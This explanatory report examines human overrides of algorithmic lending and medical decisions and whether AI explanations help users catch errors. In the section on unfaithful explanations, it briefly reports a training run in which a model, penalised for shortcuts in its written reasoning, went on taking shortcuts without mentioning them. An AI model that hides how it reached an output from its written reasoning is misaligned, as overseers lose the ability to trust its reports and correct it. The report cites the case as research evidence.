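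Both estimates also understate the benefit of turning away bad borrowers, because Chen and colleagues assume that the same share of the loan would have been repaid under the model's recommendation. Even in the revision, officers granted 27% more credit than the model recommended but earned only 9% more profit.

### Why some overrides did better than others

Chen and colleagues are more interested in when officers add value than in their average contribution. The table shows how much higher or lower that contribution was in particular circumstances, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. All figures come from the December draft; the revision uses some different measures.

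| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's comments mention family support | 7.7% | +0.9 |
| Officer's comments explain a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.6 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower share a hometown | 5.0% | −1.1 |
| Officer is behind colleagues on approvals | 55.1% | −0.7 |
| Borrower has loans from other institutions | 38.3% | −1.4 |
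| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.2 |

Soft information can change the meaning of a recorded fact. A pending lawsuit usually suggests risk, but one officer noted that the borrower was the plaintiff. Another wrote that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and would support the business. Soft information helped most when officers approved loans that the model had refused.

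These gains may have another explanation. Very few borrowers in the data failed to repay their principal, so larger loans usually earned more. If officers wrote about family support mainly to justify larger loans, those loans would look more profitable even if the information did not help predict repayment.

Personal ties and targets had the opposite effect. Officers may be lenient with people from their hometown, and officers with more approvals are likely to earn a higher bonus. The company adds to the pressure by displaying each officer's progress on a large screen. Fatigue mattered less, though results were slightly worse during the busiest hours of the day.

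The largest difference involved borrowers with other loans. The December draft attributes it to the difficulty of complex cases, while the revision attributes it to algorithm aversion, because officers could see a tag on these loans and should have known that the model was better at assessing them. The result fits both explanations, but a lender would simplify the officers' task if the first were true and try to persuade them to trust the model more if the second were.

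In July 2024, the company's performance reviews began giving the default rate of an officer's recent loans the same weight as the number of approvals. Soft information then added more value and hometown ties did less damage, but pressure from colleagues, fatigue and the problem with borrowers who had other loans all became worse. Other things may have changed at the same time, so the new policy may not explain all of these changes.

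### Giving lenders more discretion

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied companies that give trade credit, letting business customers pay later. The companies relied on a third party's machine-generated credit scores. The researchers randomly gave half the companies a slider for adjusting the scores with their own judgement. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, companies with the slider reduced their credit risk more on average than those without it, especially with private clients that had no social media accounts. The model may have had little information about those clients.

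The experiment compared more discretion with less, so it does not show how people compare with a model acting alone. A company can also reduce its risk by giving less credit, but it may lose good customers. Trade credit is short-term and has no explicit interest rate, so the result may not apply to ordinary loans.

At the US platform LendingClub, human reviewers were stricter than the algorithm. The platform randomly selected some borrowers for verification, which allowed Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, to compare borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. Those who went through human review received significantly higher interest rates, and the increases helped predict defaults even after accounting for the algorithm's assessment. Because higher rates can themselves cause defaults, the researchers used a 2016 funding shock to separate that effect from the reviewers'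 ability to detect risk. They concluded that reviewers were mainly detecting risk that the algorithm had missed.

Woo and colleagues argue that reviewers interpreted the same information differently, although verification might have given them new information. The researchers also suspect that part of the increase came from reviewers' caution. Reviewers can therefore improve the ranking of borrowers and still charge many of them too much.

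### Spotting contradictions in a model's reasons

Two field experiments in microlending tested whether people make better changes to a model's recommendations when they know more about the borrower and the model's reasons. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian microlender. Some evaluators saw 12 standard items about each applicant, such as income and payment history. Others saw about 60 additional items, including online purchases, phone use and how often the applicant visited places such as malls and hospitals.

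In *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025), 10.6% of loans defaulted when people decided alone with the larger set of data, and 5.2% defaulted when the model decided with the same data. The rate fell to 3.1% when people had that data, the model's recommendation and an explanation of it. People did not improve on the model when they had only the extra data or only the explanation.

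A lender can lower its default rate by refusing more people, so the fall from 5.2% to 3.1% does not prove that the decisions were better. But Lu and Zhang also found that predictions became more accurate, which suggests a real improvement.

The evaluators also reduced a gender gap. The model put women at a disadvantage because it relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men. People who saw the explanations tended to correct for this. Their own preferences may have contributed. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's research page, describes another study in which human evaluators of microloans were biased in favour of women.

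In the second experiment, from *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2026) asked evaluators to decide on each application, look at an algorithm's recommendation and then make a final decision. They varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than those of either the people or the algorithm alone.

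In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not substantially change how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more selective. By the override identity, better-chosen overrides raise accuracy even if their number stays the same.

Evaluators chose better cases when they noticed that the algorithm contradicted itself, such as by recommending refusal while highlighting a stable income and a clean repayment record. Such contradictions made evaluators more likely to disagree, and more likely to be right when they did. Evaluators whose way of deciding differed more from the algorithm's also disagreed more often, but they didn't add more value, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

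Most of the benefit went to applicants whom the algorithm would have wrongly refused. Lu says evaluators reduced these refusals without approving significantly more borrowers who defaulted.

Seeing the model's reasons increased the value that people added when they had rich information about the applicant, but reduced it when they had limited information. Perhaps people with limited information had no good way to check the reasons, and so disagreed with the model in the wrong cases. Similarly, in *Credit where credit is due* (2025), an experiment by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, consumers who learned more about a lending algorithm became more confident but were worse on average at judging its decisions.

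Soft information may also become less reliable as applicants use language models to write their applications. Lu's page describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. When 15% to 30% of applicants used a language model, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers without more defaults. When 60% to 75% did, the applications became too similar to reveal much about the applicants, and evaluators made less effort, became more cautious and made worse decisions. If most applicants used language models, a loan officer would have less reason to override a model's recommendation because of a convincing written story.

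### Advice to investors

In investment advice, an adviser decides whether to change a model's recommendation, and a customer decides whether to follow the result. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied both decisions in a field experiment with a large European savings bank. Some customers received advice from AI alone, and others received advice on which a human banker had the final say.

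The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow advice given with a banker than advice from AI alone, especially for riskier decisions. This left them better off financially.

Suppose that following the advice earns a customer an extra €100 on average, whether or not a banker has reviewed it. If 50% of customers follow the AI's advice and 60% follow the reviewed advice, the review adds an average of €10 per customer without improving the advice. If following the advice instead lost customers €100, the review would increase the average loss by €10. Customers may take a banker's approval as a sign of better advice, but in this experiment it mainly made them more willing to follow advice that was already good.

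A model can also use human judgement as an input. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Cao and colleagues built an AI stock analyst, then added human analysts' forecasts to its data. The human forecasts were more valuable for companies with volatile earnings, a high risk of financial distress or many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. A model that learns from past results how much weight to give human forecasts can use people's knowledge without letting them override its output.

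Analysts also rely on language models in their ordinary work. Bertomeu and colleagues (2025), whose study Chen and colleagues also summarize, used Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment and found that using language models influenced analysts' forecasts. Studying such a ban can reveal reliance that analysts might not admit to in a survey.

### When an override pays

According to the override identity, people add value when they outperform the model in the cases they change. The studies provide different kinds of evidence on whether they do.

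| Setting | Effect of people's changes |
|---|---|
| Chinese small-business loans (Chen and colleagues) | Close to zero on average; the sign depends on an assumption |
| Microloans with rich data and explanations (Lu and Zhang) | Fewer defaults than the model alone |
| Microloans with a first decision before the advice (Wang and colleagues) | Better decisions than the model alone |
| Trade credit (Costello and colleagues) | Lower risk with more discretion; no comparison with the model alone |
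| LendingClub (Woo and colleagues) | Better prediction of default; effect on profit unclear |
| Investment advice (Yang and colleagues) | No loss of quality; customers followed the advice more |

A loan officer who overrides the model can be right most of the time and still lose the lender money, because a default loses more than a repaid loan earns. In the earlier example, the lender earns $800 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default. If an officer approves applicants whom the model refused, and four out of five repay, the lender loses an average of $560 per loan. More than 88% of them (6,000/6,800) have to repay for the lender to profit. Refusing applicants whom the model approved pays off if more than 12% of them would have defaulted. A lender that considers only its own profit therefore has good reason to let officers refuse more people, even though most of those people might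 have repaid.

The Chinese lender, by contrast, usually recovered at least the principal after a default. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. If a default costs $1,000 instead of $6,000, an officer who approves applicants the model refused needs to be right about only 56% of them. This may be why officers there could approve so many loans against the model's advice without a large loss. A lender that cannot recover its money as easily could lose heavily if its officers did the same. The profit figures also leave out the harm that the collection methods do to borrowers and their families.

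## What an added explanation changes

In one of the microlending experiments, a model's reasons helped evaluators who had rich information about the borrower and hindered those who had little. Experiments in medicine and consumer credit have also produced mixed results. An explanation usually makes people more willing to follow a model, which helps when the model is right and hurts when the model is wrong. Explanations help people tell whether the model is right mainly when they point to something people can check themselves.

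### How explanations are made

A feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs. This is easy to do for a logistic regression because each input has a fixed weight. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) multiplied each number in a loan application by its weight and drew the results as bars pointing towards on-time or late repayment. In a neural network or a set of boosted trees, the effect of one input depends on the others, so no input has a single weight to show.

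Many tools get around this with Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The tool adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction when it joins. For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The prediction v(S) uses the applicant's actual values for the inputs in S and typical values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

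Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of default for a borrower with typical income and debt. For an applicant with a low income and high debts, the low income alone would raise the risk to 14%, the high debts alone would raise it to 20%, and together they raise it to 30%.

| Order | Points added by income | Points added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 4 (10% to 14%) | 16 (14% to 30%) |
| Debt first | 10 (20% to 30%) | 10 (10% to 20%) |
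| Average (Shapley value) | 7 | 13 |

The predicted 30% is the baseline of 10 points plus 7 for income and 13 for debt. Six of these points arise only because the applicant has both problems, and the Shapley method splits them equally between income and debt. The values therefore don't show what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. With a typical income, the applicant's risk would fall from 30% to 20%, a drop of 10 points rather than the 7 assigned to income. With 40 inputs, there are about 1.1 trillion possible sets of inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

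A heat map does something similar for images. One popular method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of a neural network, which produces coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM estimates how much a score, such as the one for melanoma, would rise if each grid responded more strongly. It weights the grids by these estimates, adds them up and stretches the result over the photograph, with the warmest colours where the total is highest.

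Software finds similar past cases by converting each image or record into a list of numbers, so that cases the model treats alike have similar lists. It then retrieves the stored cases closest to the new one, along with their confirmed diagnoses, and the user compares them by eye.

In some systems, the language model that writes the rationale also produces the answer. In others, a separate model makes the prediction, and the language model writes reasons for it afterwards.

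### Why an explanation can misstate what drove the output

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the output. Users can rarely tell whether an explanation is faithful, because they can judge only whether it sounds reasonable.

Two attribution methods can give different results for the same prediction. In the loan example, an analyst could replace each of the applicant's values in turn with a typical one and measure how far the risk falls, which gives 10 points for income and 16 for debt. Another could start from the typical borrower and change one value at a time to the applicant's, which gives 4 and 10. Income accounts for 38% of the total by the first method, 29% by the second and 35% by Shapley values. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. With more inputs, methods can also differ on which input matters most. The choice of a "typical"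 borrower also affects the result, because an income that is low among approved borrowers may be ordinary among all applicants.

Heat maps can be unstable or too vague to be useful. According to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, some kinds are noisy and change substantially when the image changes slightly, while Grad-CAM may highlight a broad region instead of a precise structure. Even a stable map shows only where the network found evidence. If it highlights a whole mole, the dermatologist still doesn't know whether the network responded to the colour, the border or the texture. In Rudin's example, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight much the same areas of a dog photograph.

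Showing users similar past cases can mislead them if the software selects only cases that match its prediction. Suppose that, of the ten stored images most similar to a patient's mole, six show harmless moles and four show melanomas. If the model predicts melanoma and the software retrieves only images with that label, the user sees the four melanomas and none of the harmless moles, so a wrong prediction would seem well supported.

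Written rationales are the explanations least closely tied to the model's calculation. A language model that justifies another model's prediction may have no information about how that model reached it. Even when one model writes both the reasoning and the answer, the reasoning can omit what affected the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, after which the model more often took shortcuts without mentioning them.

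### Written rationales for lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared all of these except feature attributions for tabular data. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on the published version, and the main figures it gives match those in the preprint.

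In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the predicted label, or a rationale by GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with judging the images without the AI.

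| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they made people follow the AI more without helping them judge it better. Lay people also responded to rationales that dermatologists rated as poor. When the AI was right but the explanation was of low quality, participants with a rationale did 11.7 points better than those with a heat map. In one wrong prediction, GPT-4V described an unusual but harmless mole as asymmetrical. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and a reader without training has little chance of spotting what is wrong with the explanation.

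The results differed in the second experiment, in which Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name the disease in each image without a list of options. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when the AI gave only a prediction and by 17.7 points when it also gave a written rationale. Adding the rationale seemed to reduce the gain, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: −20.7 to +4.4 points).

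Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, as does Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. But the physicians had few right answers to lose. If their accuracy on the images the AI got wrong was also 11.5%, losing the same proportion of right answers as the lay users would have lowered it by only two to four percentage points, which is hard to detect. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also have shown no loss of accuracy, despite deferring completely.

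To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. Their share was 6.7 percentage points higher than the physicians' after adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). This supports the idea that experience protects people, but the definition also includes people who ignored the AI and couldn't diagnose the images it got wrong, which is probably more common among students than physicians.

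The same problem affects the finding that weaker participants deferred more. Before seeing any advice, deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the others. Part of this gap is an artifact of how deference was measured, because people who found the AI's two wrong cases difficult were more likely both to start with a low score and to count as deferential.

Rationales may have given physicians a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with a rationale and 0.08 without AI. Among lay people, rationales weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague or order a test, but an experiment that scores only the diagnosis would not measure this benefit.

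### Showing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Some diagnosed each image before seeing the suggestion. Others saw it straight away, then reconsidered the image with the suggestion hidden. By the end, both groups had received the same information, and their accuracy did not differ significantly, whether the participants were lay people or physicians.

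The researchers nevertheless conclude that showing the advice first increases deference and worsens outcomes when the AI is wrong. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the advice came first, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group given written rationales. The 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, about 19 in each, so this increase amounts to three or four people.

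Asking for the doctor's diagnosis first also has a drawback. The knee radiologists described earlier answered first, and they usually kept a wrong answer even when the advice was correct. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but made little difference to those who had. Answering first protects the doctor's independent opinion, which is most valuable when the doctor often knows something the model doesn't. If the model is much more accurate than the doctor, answering first may cause more errors than it prevents.

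### Break-even accuracy

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, ran an experiment that can be used to calculate how accurate a model must be for an explanation to help on average. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs they could prescribe, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time. Half the students saw only its recommendation, and the other half also saw a written rationale. Khanna and colleagues measured students' accuracy by the percentage they put on the correct drug.

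Rationales raised accuracy by 3.3 points across all cases. They raised it from 87.4% to 93.7% when GPT-4o was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when GPT-4o was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which a good rationale multiplies the odds a student assigns to the recommended drug by the same amount whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Suppose a student thinks drug B has a 30% chance of being correct, and GPT-4o then recommends it. If GPT-4o is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other drugs, the student should now give B an 82% chance. A rationale that doubles the odds would raise this to 90%. A language model can write as fluently about a wrong drug as about the right one, whereas a human adviser might hesitate or hedge when unsure.

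Whether such an effect helps on average depends on how often the model is right. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *g* the gain from an explanation when the model is right, and *l* the loss when it is wrong. Then:

- average effect = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*
- the effect is positive when *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

For Khanna and colleagues' students, the break-even accuracy is 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. For Xu and colleagues' lay users, a written rationale, compared with a bare prediction, raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 minus 8.6) and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong (21.1 minus 14.6), so the break-even accuracy is about 58%. Each model was more accurate than its break-even accuracy, so rationales raised average accuracy in both experiments.

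These thresholds are rough. Xu and colleagues' adjusted estimate of the extra loss is 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. With that uncertainty alone, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 6% to 66%. The gain and loss could also change with a different model, since a more accurate one may make errors that are harder to notice.

A positive average can also hide harm to some users. Khanna and colleagues report separate results for students who favoured the right drug before seeing the advice and students who did not, and the two groups have very different thresholds.

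| Users | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical students (Khanna and colleagues) | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% |
| Students who started right | 0.6 | 14.4 | 96% |
| Students who started wrong | 13.9 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Lay users (Xu and colleagues) | 4.8 | 6.5 | 58% |

Students whose first answer was right had almost nothing to gain from a rationale and much to lose. The model would have to be right in 96% of these cases for the rationale to do no net harm. The model was probably right more often than usual in these cases, since questions that students find easy may also be easy for GPT-4o, but 96% is a demanding standard. A hospital can't hide the rationale only from students who started right, because nobody knows in advance who they are. But it could expect explanations to do more for trainees who are often wrong than for specialists who rarely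 are.

An average can also hide harm in difficult cases. If a model is right 85% of the time overall but only half the time on unusual moles, a written rationale would help lay users in general but make them slightly worse at judging unusual moles, which may be where they most need help.

Finally, the average gives lost and gained answers equal weight. In 1,000 of Khanna and colleagues' cases, the rationales would add the equivalent of about 46 right answers and remove about 13. If each lost answer did more than about three and a half times as much harm as each gained one prevented, patients would be worse off overall. This is plausible, since the 10% threshold for ovarian surgery implies a ratio of nine to one.

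Khanna and colleagues also tested whether it helped to show probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. They report that this made explanations more harmful. When GPT-4o was wrong, adding a rationale lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without them, although this difference could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities and a rationale were still more accurate in those cases than students who saw a single recommendation and a rationale (11.6% compared with 7.3%), but they were less accurate when GPT-4o was right (91.7% compared with 95.6%). The probabilities seem to have made students more cautious, and the rationale removed only some of that caution.

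### More detail about a credit decision

An unfaithful written rationale may mislead people, but they can also misjudge a decision when the explanation is accurate. In the FCA's experiment, 8,860 UK adults judged five decisions about fictional credit applicants. The algorithm was a decision tree, so the researchers could state its actual rules.

The first group saw all the data available to the algorithm, where the data came from, and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second saw only the factors the algorithm used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third saw those factors along with their sources and averages, and the fourth also saw the exact rule that decided the case. The table compares the first group with the other three, which learned more about how the algorithm worked.

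| Decision to judge | Correct judgements with data only | Change with more detail about the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 0 to +1 points |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 0 to +1 points |
| Refusal caused by a false record of debt collection | 92% | 0 to +2 points |
| Refusal based on one factor alone | 77% | −6 to −18 points |
| Refusal that ignored a £280,000 income | 51% | −11 to −20 points |

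Overall, people who learned more about the algorithm were 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate at judging decisions. Yet the share who felt confident about challenging a wrong decision was 4 to 6 points higher than the first group's 72%.

Participants could easily check the false record against the applicant's profile, but the algorithm's poor reasoning was harder to check. To reject the refusal that ignored a £280,000 income, they had to decide for themselves that income should have counted. The FCA researchers suggest that participants who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether it had followed its rules instead of asking whether the rules made sense. The group that saw the exact rule did worst, which fits this idea. Adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation lowered correct judgements of the refusal based on one factor by 12 points.

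Three of the five decisions in the experiment were wrong, and a usable lending model would make far fewer errors, so the average loss might be smaller in practice. But there was no offsetting gain from the correct decisions, which people in every group nearly always accepted. Every group also received an explanation, so the experiment shows that more detail can be worse than less, but it doesn't show that giving an explanation is worse than giving none.

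### When an explanation helps people catch errors

An explanation is most likely to improve someone's judgement when it makes errors quicker to check for. In the earlier example, a loan officer needed 10 minutes to check each of 40 applications, or 6 hours and 40 minutes in all. If the model gave "a debt collection account opened last year" as its main reason for a refusal, the officer might need only two minutes to look up that record. Checking all 40 files for errors of this kind would then take 1 hour and 20 minutes. A fluent paragraph about the applicant's general risk profile would save no time, and could make the officer feel that checking was unnecessary.

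Several results fit this account. In the FCA experiment, explanations that focused on the algorithm's factors slightly improved detection of the false record, probably because participants had less to look through. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma problem because it was explicit in a rule they could read. In the microlending experiment, evaluators made better overrides when they noticed that the model's reasons contradicted its recommendation.

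Spitzer and colleagues found that a step-by-step rationale helped radiologists, who have the knowledge to check a medical argument. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone, while others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale. Those with the step-by-step rationale were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

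However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the accuracy of its diagnoses, from 75% to 80%. The rationale's benefit to radiologists remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which every version of the advice was equally right or wrong. The rationale did not make radiologists noticeably more likely to accept wrong advice. They followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses whether they saw the rationale or a plain diagnosis. Radiologists given a list of five diagnoses did worse, adopting the top suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, perhaps because a long list seemed to cover every possibility.

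Melanoma researchers have tried to make explanations easier to check by using the features that dermatologists already look for. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reported that an early version's explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust but did not significantly improve accuracy compared with plain AI. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues then tested a simpler version, which showed only the explanation the model was most confident about, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). The accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with plain AI to 82.7% with explanations.

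That average combines 34 dermatologists who improved, 20 who got worse and 22 who did not change. All saw the same 16 images twice, first with plain AI and then with explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again. The explanations also took effort to use. In eye-tracking, dermatologists fixed their gaze about 17 times per image when they agreed with the explained AI and 14 times when they agreed with plain AI.

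Other experiments show that people can miss an error even when the explanation contains a clue. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 US hospital clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. They deliberately biased some of the AI models, for instance by making one diagnose pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with heat maps as explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The heat maps could highlight parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have been a warning. But two thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be biased in this way, so they may not have known what to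 look for.

Goyal and colleagues found that noticing a bias is not enough to correct it. They asked 350 people to predict whether applicants would repay small loans on time, with help from a model that the researchers had biased against women. When the model used gender directly, feature attributions made participants more likely to see it as unfair. The attributions did not have this effect when the model instead penalized applicants who had attended women's colleges. In both cases, participants who saw attributions approved fewer women than those who saw only the predictions. Decisions in the college case became fairer when the researchers added a warning about bias to the attributions. The attributions showed that the college mattered, but participants also needed to understand why that was a problem.

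Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations selectively, for example only for the 15% of cases in which the AI is most confident. They calculate that this would do better than explaining every recommendation, but that is hard to reconcile with their main result. If a rationale adds 6.3 points when the AI is right, explaining only 15% of cases would raise average accuracy by less than one point, compared with 3.3 points from explaining all cases. By the break-even formula, a hospital with users like these students should hide a rationale only when the AI's chance of being right is below about 44%. Even this rule would require well-calibrated confidence scores, because users would still see a persuasive rationale when the AI was confident and wrong.

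## Cases in which following the model did harm

Faulty models have kept patients out of care programmes and lost investors money. The people in charge could often have found the fault without understanding how the model worked, and some already knew about it.

The facts are better established in some cases than in others. Researchers measured the faults in a sepsis alert and in an algorithm that allocates extra care. A student lender and an investment firm settled with regulators, although the lender denies the allegations. Patients' claims against the insurer UnitedHealth remain unproven. The property company Zillow agreed in 2026 to pay its investors to settle a lawsuit. In the Apple Card case, by contrast, a regulator investigated a suspected fault and found no unlawful discrimination.

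### A sepsis alert that hospitals often did not test

Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, also supplies a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. When the estimate is high, the software alerts doctors and nurses, who decide whether to examine or treat the patient.

The first version of the sepsis prediction model did poorly when outside researchers tested it, most famously in 2021. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its AUC in outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would work well at another, yet *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them internally.

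*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But a missing alert delays treatment only if the staff also fail to notice the illness. The AUC doesn't show how often that happened or how many patients were harmed.

An explanation would probably not have exposed the problem. The first version was a penalized regression, similar to logistic regression, with the same fixed weights at every hospital. It was opaque mainly because Epic kept it proprietary. A hospital that could read the weights might have questioned some of them, but it would still have had to test the model on its own patients to learn how well they worked.

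Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses boosted trees, so it is more complex than the first, and its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 in a study of 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. The added complexity may not explain these results, because Epic also trains this version on each hospital's own data and uses a newer definition of sepsis.

Even the second version produced many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the AUC is 0.87, and the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 40 of the 50 cases would also set off about 215 false alarms. Only about one alert in six would be correct, and staff who learn this may start to ignore all the alerts.

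The second version's inputs include the drugs a patient has received. If a score rises because a doctor has already started antibiotics, the alert is accurate but gives the doctor no new information. A feature attribution could show the doctor that the antibiotics raised the score, but an evaluation that uses each patient's highest score from the whole stay could count the late alert as a success.

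### Extra care for patients with high predicted costs

Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one that affected millions of patients. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness.

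Cost is a poor measure of illness when some people have less access to care. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist regularly and will have $12,000 in medical bills next year, while the other struggles to get appointments and will have $7,000. A model that ranks need by predicted cost will place the second patient lower even if it predicts both bills perfectly, yet that patient may need more help.

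The researchers found the fault by comparing Black and White patients with the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures measure who received help, and the effect on patients' health depends on how much that help achieved.

A feature attribution could easily have made the score look sound by listing earlier hospital stays and chronic diseases, which are sensible reasons to expect high costs and also sound like reasons to offer extra care. Users instead needed to know that the score predicted spending. An interpretable model trained to predict the same costs would have reproduced the bias because, like the pneumonia models, it would have accurately predicted the wrong outcome.

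### Pressure to keep to an algorithm's estimate

UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how many days of care a patient will need after an illness or injury, using data from about six million patients. The insurer sells Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. In a class action filed in November 2023, patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to cut off coverage too early. Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the suit could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

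*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the claim of the lead plaintiff, the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family disagreed with the decision and paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

The public learned of the tool from reporting by the news outlet STAT and then from the lawsuit. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites STAT's account of internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool. In the documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the estimated number of days, and staff who missed the target risked discipline.

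A 1% margin leaves almost no room for judgement. If it applied to each patient, an employee could depart from a 20-day estimate by about five hours. If it applied to an average, an employee with 100 such patients could allow 20 extra days across all of them, and one patient who needed three more weeks would exceed that. Experiments usually treat over-reliance as the user's mistake, but an employee with a target like this may follow an estimate that looks wrong because they could lose their job for overriding it.

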